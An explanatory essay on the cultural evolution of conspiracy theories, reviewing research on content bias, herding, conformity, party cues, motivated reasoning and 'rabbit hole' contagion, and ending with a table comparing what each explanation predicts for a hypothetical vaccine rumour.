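Researchers in cultural evolution study how ideas and habits spread and change as people copy one another. They use the term "content bias" when something in an idea makes people more likely to remember or repeat it. The psychologist Joe Stubbersfield (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories: A Cultural Evolution Theory approach*, argues that conspiracy theories have several such features. They usually describe a threat, often to health or fertility, and a hostile group behind it. They also contain gossip about well-known people, and they attribute events such as epidemics to somebody's intentions when nobody may have intended them.

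One such story accuses outsiders of abducting children for blood rituals. Romans told it about Christians, Christians told it about Jews for centuries, and QAnon's followers now tell it about politicians and celebrities. Retelling can also make a true story more frightening. Between 1932 and 1972, researchers in the Tuskegee study withheld treatment from hundreds of Black American men with syphilis while letting them think they were being treated. In a common version today, the researchers deliberately infected the men.

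People may have good reason to take warnings seriously. *Electoral fortunes reverse, mindsets do not* points out that ignoring a real danger often does much more harm than taking a needless precaution. If it does 20 times as much harm, the precaution is worthwhile whenever the danger is more than about 5 percent likely. Someone can therefore act on a warning, and pass it on, while thinking it is probably false. This argument is weaker for warnings about vaccines, because refusing a vaccine is also risky. People may also pass on warnings for the sake of their reputation, since *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence* proposes that others judge those who do so to be more competent.

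Researchers test content biases with transmission chains, which work like the game of broken telephone. In *From Storytelling to Facebook*, Acerbi (2022) had 1,080 British participants retell short stories in chains of three. Half the chains began with a version containing one negative, threatening or disgusting detail, and half with a neutral version. Participants passed on more of the stories that contained negative or threatening details, but disgusting details made no clear difference.

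Another 1,200 people said whether they would share the same stories online. A negative detail multiplied the odds of sharing by about 1.9 when people would post anonymously and 1.8 when they would share with friends. A threatening detail had no clear effect, perhaps because sharing a post doesn't require anyone to remember it. Participants in these experiments never saw how many other people had liked or believed a story, so popularity cannot explain the results.

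Content can also matter more than who is speaking. In *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021) asked 163 people to listen to invented creation myths, read in high-status or low-status accents, and then retell them. On average, people recalled 14 percent of the details. The study's estimates imply that a detail with that chance of recall would have a 16 percent chance if the speaker had a high-status accent, 24 percent if the detail concerned survival, and 56 percent if it broke the rules of biology. The study tested memory rather than belief, and an accent is a rather weak sign of prestige.

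If content decides which theories spread, the same ones should do well in every separate population, whoever hears them first. In a cascade, a theory could succeed in one town and fail in the next because different people spoke first. But as Stubbersfield acknowledges, almost every conspiracy theory involves a threat and a hostile group, so a bias toward such content cannot explain why one theory spreads more than another, or why some people believe it and others don't.

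### Popular tweets and attractive tweets

Youngblood, Stubbersfield and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity bias in the spread of voter fraud conspiracy theory tweets*, compared herding and content directly. They studied nearly four million tweets from 341,676 users in a community that promoted claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. In their model, the chance that an active user retweets a particular tweet is proportional to

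(retweets so far)^a × (poster's followers)^d × (attractiveness)^c ÷ (age)^g

They ran the model 500,000 times and estimated which values would best reproduce how retweets were actually distributed.

The estimate for c was 4.6, which means that a tweet one standard deviation more attractive than average is about 24 times as likely to get a retweet as an average one. The estimate for a was only 0.3, which means that a tweet with ten times as many retweets as another is about twice as likely to get the next one. It would be ten times as likely if people retweeted in proportion to popularity. Youngblood and colleagues conclude that popularity was largely irrelevant. However, their range for a includes values at which the tweet with ten times as many retweets has almost no advantage and values at which it is eight times as likely to get the next one. They also could not separate users' choices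 from the effects of Twitter's recommendation algorithm.

The result for content is also less clear than it looks, because the researchers did not measure attractiveness in this model but inferred it from the fact that some tweets did far better than others. When they measured emotional tone separately, a tweet one standard deviation more negative received only about 4 percent more retweets according to their table, or 5.7 percent according to their text. Measured features such as length, tone and follower numbers accounted for about 10 percent of the variation, and adding the poster's identity raised this to 68 percent. Some of a tweet's apparent attractiveness may therefore come from who wrote it.

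The study also covers only people who were already promoting the theory, so it shows which messages they passed on but not how anyone came to believe that the election was stolen.

### Copying the majority and copying the prestigious

Researchers in cultural evolution define conformity as a disproportionate tendency to copy the most common behaviour. If 70 percent of the people around a conformist hold a view, the conformist has a more than 70 percent chance of adopting it, perhaps 80. If 30 percent hold it, the chance is below 30 percent, perhaps 20. Conformity therefore makes majority views spread until minority views die out.

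Conformity resembles herding because the number of believers decides the outcome, but a conformist gives every believer the same weight. Suppose two people start a rumour, a thousand follow them, and the first two then admit they were wrong. A careful person in an information cascade should lose confidence, because the thousand followers added no evidence, while a conformist should carry on believing the rumour.

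Stubbersfield doubts that conformity explains most conspiracy theories, because few of them have majority support in any population. One exception is the claim that fraud decided the 2020 election, which most Republicans accepted in a March 2021 poll. Conformity could also operate within a circle of friends, as a local cascade does.

People who copy prestigious figures follow those whom others defer to, even on subjects outside those figures' expertise. The video *Plandemic*, which claimed that a secret group had planned the coronavirus pandemic, relied heavily on the supposed expertise of Judy Mikovits, a former virologist. By then the journal *Science* had retracted a paper of hers and she had lost her job over concerns about her integrity. Viewers watched the video 1.8 million times on Facebook before the company removed it, but that doesn't show that her credentials persuaded them. Two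 experiments that Stubbersfield reviews found no effect of prestige on which quotations people chose or on the transmission of arguments.

Acquaintances may matter more than celebrities. *It's not social media* (Dolan, 2025) found that people were more likely to believe conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump if they had heard them from people they knew than from social media or the news. *Exposure to Credibility-Enhancing Displays Predicts Adoption of Conspiracy Beliefs* (2023) found that the strongest predictor of conspiracy belief was having seen others act on such beliefs. For example, a friend who refuses to vaccinate her children is more convincing than one who only repeats a rumour. Both findings are correlations, and people with suspicious friends may have been suspicious already.

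### Leaders and party labels

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that most people take their opinions from political leaders and commentators. A message changes someone's mind only if they hear it and accept it. People who follow politics closely hear more messages, but they are better at recognising and rejecting those from the other side.

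The people most open to persuasion may therefore be those who pay a moderate amount of attention. Suppose they have a 60 percent chance of hearing a message and a 60 percent chance of accepting it if they do, so 36 percent change their minds. If people who pay little attention have a 20 percent chance of hearing it and an 80 percent chance of accepting it, 16 percent change their minds. If those who pay close attention have a 95 percent chance of hearing it and a 15 percent chance of accepting it, 14 percent do. In the simple cascade model, by contrast, a speaker's party makes no difference.

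*Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003) tested how much a party's endorsement matters. Liberal and conservative students read an invented news report about a welfare plan. One version of the plan gave a family with one child almost $800 a month, plus food stamps, job training and college tuition. The other gave $250 a month and almost nothing else. According to the report, 95 percent of one party's members in the House of Representatives supported the plan, compared with only 10 percent of the other party's.

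| Average support for the plan, from 1 to 7 | Own party in favour | Other party in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal students | 5.46 | 3.15 |
| Conservative students | 5.49 | 2.69 |

Liberals supported even the harsh plan if Democrats did, and conservatives supported even the generous one if Republicans did. The plan's generosity had no direct effect on either group. Yet students said its details had influenced them much more than their party had.

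The number of supporters cannot explain this. If the two parties are equally large, about 52 percent of the House supports the plan in either case, and the only difference is which party provides most of that support.

The students may have treated the endorsement as evidence about the policy rather than followed their party blindly. In a later experiment, Cohen found that the endorsement changed what students assumed the policy would do. Someone who trusts their party to have studied a plan may reasonably infer that it has merits the newspaper left out. The students were committed partisans, and the analysis included only 72 of them.

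More recent work supports the idea that people use party labels when they lack other information. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which giving people details of a policy weakened the influence of party labels, but getting them to think harder did not. Someone who cared only about loyalty would have had no reason to respond to the details.

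The effects can be small when people already have firm opinions. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* examined proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. When a message came from their own party, Democrats' support for combining this with emissions cuts rose from 62 to 65 percent, and Republicans' policy preferences stayed largely the same. Effects measured right after a message may also fade. *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment* argues that if most of a large effect disappeared within ten minutes, it would be hard to call party labels powerful.

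Hertz (2021) repeated an experiment by Anthony Fowler and William Howell and found that partisans changed their policy views in response to leaders of both parties. If people trust only their own side, an opponent's endorsement should have no effect or reduce their support for the policy.

### Borrowed understanding

Ordinary believers in a group can also trust one another. In *Conspiracy Theory as Individual and Group Behavior*, Fernbach and Bogard (2023) describe a talk Fernbach attended at a conference near Denver for people who think the earth is flat. The talk was about how an eclipse would look from a flat earth and from a round one. The people near him nodded along, but when he asked them afterwards whether they could picture the difference, they realised it was harder than they had thought.

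Fernbach and Bogard attribute this to what psychologists call the community of knowledge. People rely on others for most of what they know and tend to mistake their group's understanding for their own. Seeing an expert fill a board with equations can make a listener more confident without giving them any evidence they could repeat.

The group also teaches its members whom to trust. Flat-earthers disregard NASA but accept observations by fellow members. During an argument about whether the sun can shine for 24 hours in the far north, one of them flew to Scandinavia and reported that it can. The community then changed its theory. This is almost the opposite of an information cascade, because one person's new private evidence overturned what many others had said. It also shows that a fellow member can correct such a group on a detail, though the members still thought the earth was flat.

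These observations come from a single conference, and an experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could ask believers to explain their theory step by step. If believers are confident because they mistake other people's understanding for their own, discovering gaps in their explanation should make them less confident. People who knowingly follow others' judgement should be less affected, because they never thought they could explain the theory themselves.

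### Wanting a claim to be true

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence partly by whether it supports a conclusion one wants to reach. Acharya, Park and Zaidman (2025), in *Motivated Reasoning and Information Aggregation*, add a form of it to the simplest cascade model. Each person would like their own signal to be right. If the evidence gives the answer favoured by that signal a probability of P, they act as though the probability were

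w + (1 − w) × P

where w measures how much the wish counts, from 0 to 1.

Suppose that signals are right 60 percent of the time, and that Carol has heard two people say "true" but her own signal favours "false". She should think "false" is 40 percent likely. If w is 0.2, she acts as though it were 52 percent likely and says "false". This delays cascades until one answer has a lead of three and makes them more accurate, like the stubbornness in the urn experiments. If w is 0.4, a cascade needs a lead of five and is right 88 percent of the time. Once w reaches 0.5, nobody follows anyone else, and each person is right only 60 percent of the time.

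Political motivated reasoning is different, because people want their group's answer to be right, whatever their own signal. If a whole group wanted a claim to be true and w were 0.4, then under the same formula members would say "true" as long as the evidence made the claim at least one-sixth likely. A single unfavourable signal still leaves it 40 percent likely, so everyone would say "true" from the start. An observer could easily mistake this for a cascade, since people's answers don't depend on their private evidence, but each person would give the same answer without having heard anyone else.

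The evidence that political identity distorts reasoning is mixed. Earlier research had suggested that people who are good with numbers use that skill selectively, to defend their side. In *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) asked 1,000 adults to interpret invented figures on gun control and crime. They found this pattern when they classified people by their existing attitude to the issue, but not when they classified them by political identity. Showing the figures on number lines instead of in tables improved accuracy by 75 percent, whether or not the subject was political, so some apparent bias may be ordinary difficulty with tables.

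### Different sources, ordinary reasoning

Much of what looks like motivated reasoning could come from trusting different sources. Suppose a health agency announces that a vaccine is safe, and Ann and Bob each start out 50 percent sure that it is. Ann thinks the agency would say so 90 percent of the time if the vaccine were safe and 20 percent of the time if it were not, so she should become 82 percent sure. Bob thinks the agency would say so either way, so he should stay at 50 percent. If a doctor whom only Bob trusts then says that the vaccine is dangerous, Bob becomes more worried and Ann does not.

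Both use Bayes' rule correctly, although each may accuse the other of ignoring evidence. Fernbach and Bogard similarly suggest that conspiracy believers may be doing "fairly typical reasoning from a different set of premises". This defends their reasoning more than their beliefs, because Bob may have had poor grounds for distrusting the agency in the first place.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking people to rate how much they trust various sources before showing them any claims. If people simply update on what trusted sources say, those ratings should predict how much they change their minds, whether or not they welcome the news. If they stop trusting a source only when it says something unwelcome, motivated reasoning is more likely. Even that would not be conclusive, because it is sensible to trust a source less after it says something one has good reason to think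 false.

People may also answer a factual question with something they don't believe, to show which side they are on (Dolan 2024, *Expressive responding*). Unlike people who fear disapproval, they may do this willingly, even in an anonymous survey.

Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to stop professing beliefs out of party loyalty. In *Do you really believe that?*, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to agree that US temperatures had risen over the past century. When participants could earn money for accurate estimates, the two parties' estimates on global warming did not differ significantly. Each party still expected the other's paid estimates to differ along party lines. Agreeing with a statement and estimating a figure are different tasks, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that polls can exaggerate how many people sincerely hold a partisan belief. People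 who read those polls may then adopt a belief that others only professed.

### Believing one theory, then another

People who accept one conspiracy theory tend to accept others, sometimes even ones that contradict each other. A general distrust of powerful people would explain this, and also why the most suspicious third of Americans in the poll described earlier accepted so many more theories than the least suspicious third. A cascade on one subject gives no obvious reason to believe an unrelated theory, unless a person's friends promote both.

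*The motivations and reputational consequences of spreading conspiracy theories* discusses the idea that such suspicion evolved as a defence against hostile groups. If so, conspiracy beliefs should become more common during conflicts between groups, even if the number of visible believers stays the same. *Conspiracy Theories as Culturally Evolved Epistemologies* notes that researchers still disagree about whether a general disposition exists.

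Accepting one theory might also make a person more receptive to the next. Tschofenig, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026), in *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions*, looked for this effect in 7.6 million tweets by 7,416 users during the first months of the pandemic. They recorded when each user first endorsed each of 15 conspiracy theories, including several about vaccines. Just after a first endorsement, a user's chance of endorsing another theory was almost 20 times that of users who had not yet endorsed any. It fell back to the level of those users after about 17 days, but after a seventh endorsement this took about 38 days. The theories fell into groups of related ones, and users moved about twice as fast to a theory in a group they had already entered as to one in a new group.

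The researchers argue that each endorsement changes a user's outlook and makes similar theories more plausible, and that a model in which theories don't affect one another cannot produce the rise in risk. That is true for any one person, but not for a mixed population. Suppose that 98 percent of users have a 0.1 percent daily chance of endorsing a theory, that the other 2 percent have a 10 percent chance, and that these chances never change. The average chance across all users is 0.3 percent. Most of those who endorse a theory on the first day come from the small group, so their average daily chance of endorsing another is 6.7 percent, more than 20 times as high. Stable differences between people could therefore produce much of the rise in risk.

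Surveys that follow the same people over time suggest a smaller effect. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research supports the “rabbit hole” model of conspiratorial thinking* that believing one theory made people slightly more likely to believe others later.

Tschofenig and colleagues also measured how much the number of believers matters, which few studies have done. They counted how many of a user's contacts had shared a theory in the previous 14 days. For a user's first endorsement, extra contacts soon stopped making a difference. For later ones, having four or more such contacts instead of one almost doubled the chance of endorsement. The researchers see this as a sign of complex contagion, but the effect was weaker than even simple contagion would produce. If each contact had a separate 10 percent chance of persuading someone, four would persuade 34 percent, more than three times as many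 as one.

The levelling-off for first endorsements fits several explanations. In a rational cascade, later followers add no information, so their number shouldn't matter. Their number also shouldn't matter if one contact is enough to bring a good story to someone's attention.

### A vaccine rumour under each explanation

Stubbersfield mentions a widespread claim that vaccination is part of a plot to sterilise certain groups. In a hypothetical example, such a rumour about a new vaccine has spread through a community, and a leader whom many members trust has endorsed it. The table shows what each explanation predicts under three separate changes to this example. In the first, the early believers are other ordinary members with different private evidence. In the second, people see the same posts from the same friends, but not how many others agree. In the third, the leader announces, without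 giving reasons, that the vaccine is safe.

| Explanation | Different early believers | Numbers hidden | Leader reverses position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | The community might have rejected the rumour | People rely more on their own evidence | Doubters waver, whichever side they support |
| Double counting | The outcome might differ, with equally strong confidence | Confidence falls, mostly among those who heard the rumour late | Little change, because one voice opposes hundreds |
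| Fear of disapproval | The community might publicly reject the rumour | People find it easier to voice doubts | Public answers shift if dissent now looks safe |
| Repetition | Little change if people hear the rumour as often | Little change | Little change, and repeating the rumour to deny it may make it more familiar |
| Content | Little change, because the story is equally frightening | Little change | Little change |
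| Trusted sources | Little change unless people trust the new believers more or less | Little change | Belief falls among those who trust the leader |
| Group loyalty | Little change unless the rumour becomes linked to another group | Little change if people know their group's position | The leader's supporters change their stated views |
| General distrust | Much the same people believe | Little change | Suspicious people may conclude that someone has got to the leader |

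Hiding the numbers is the easiest of these to try, since a platform could do it for a random half of its users. Judging by the popularity experiments described earlier, the effect on belief might be modest. If a visible count makes the rumour look 20 points more popular than people would otherwise guess, hiding the count should lower belief by about four points. A larger fall would suggest that people give more weight to numbers on a real platform than in a survey.

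Researchers can't rerun the start of a rumour, but they can introduce an unfamiliar claim to many separate groups, as Macy and colleagues did with political statements. If the claim gains similar support in every group, its content or the participants' existing outlook is a more likely explanation than herding. Using a harmless claim would avoid spreading a real vaccine scare.

A leader's reversal is especially useful for separating trust from loyalty. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope compared people's responses to liberal and conservative positions attributed to Donald Trump. In a student replication of their study, Hajjar found that many Republican Trump supporters moved towards whichever position they thought was his. Either trust or loyalty could explain this. To tell them apart, researchers could pay supporters for accurate answers about the vaccine after the leader's announcement. Supporters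 who trust the leader's judgement should still say that the vaccine is safer than they had thought, while those who were only showing support should move back towards their earlier estimate.

These explanations can also combine. A leader might publicise the rumour, and its frightening content might then keep people repeating it after the leader has disowned it. The leader's reversal would then come too late to show why people first believed the rumour. Researchers would need to compare it with a reversal in the rumour's first few days, when most believers had heard it only from the leader.
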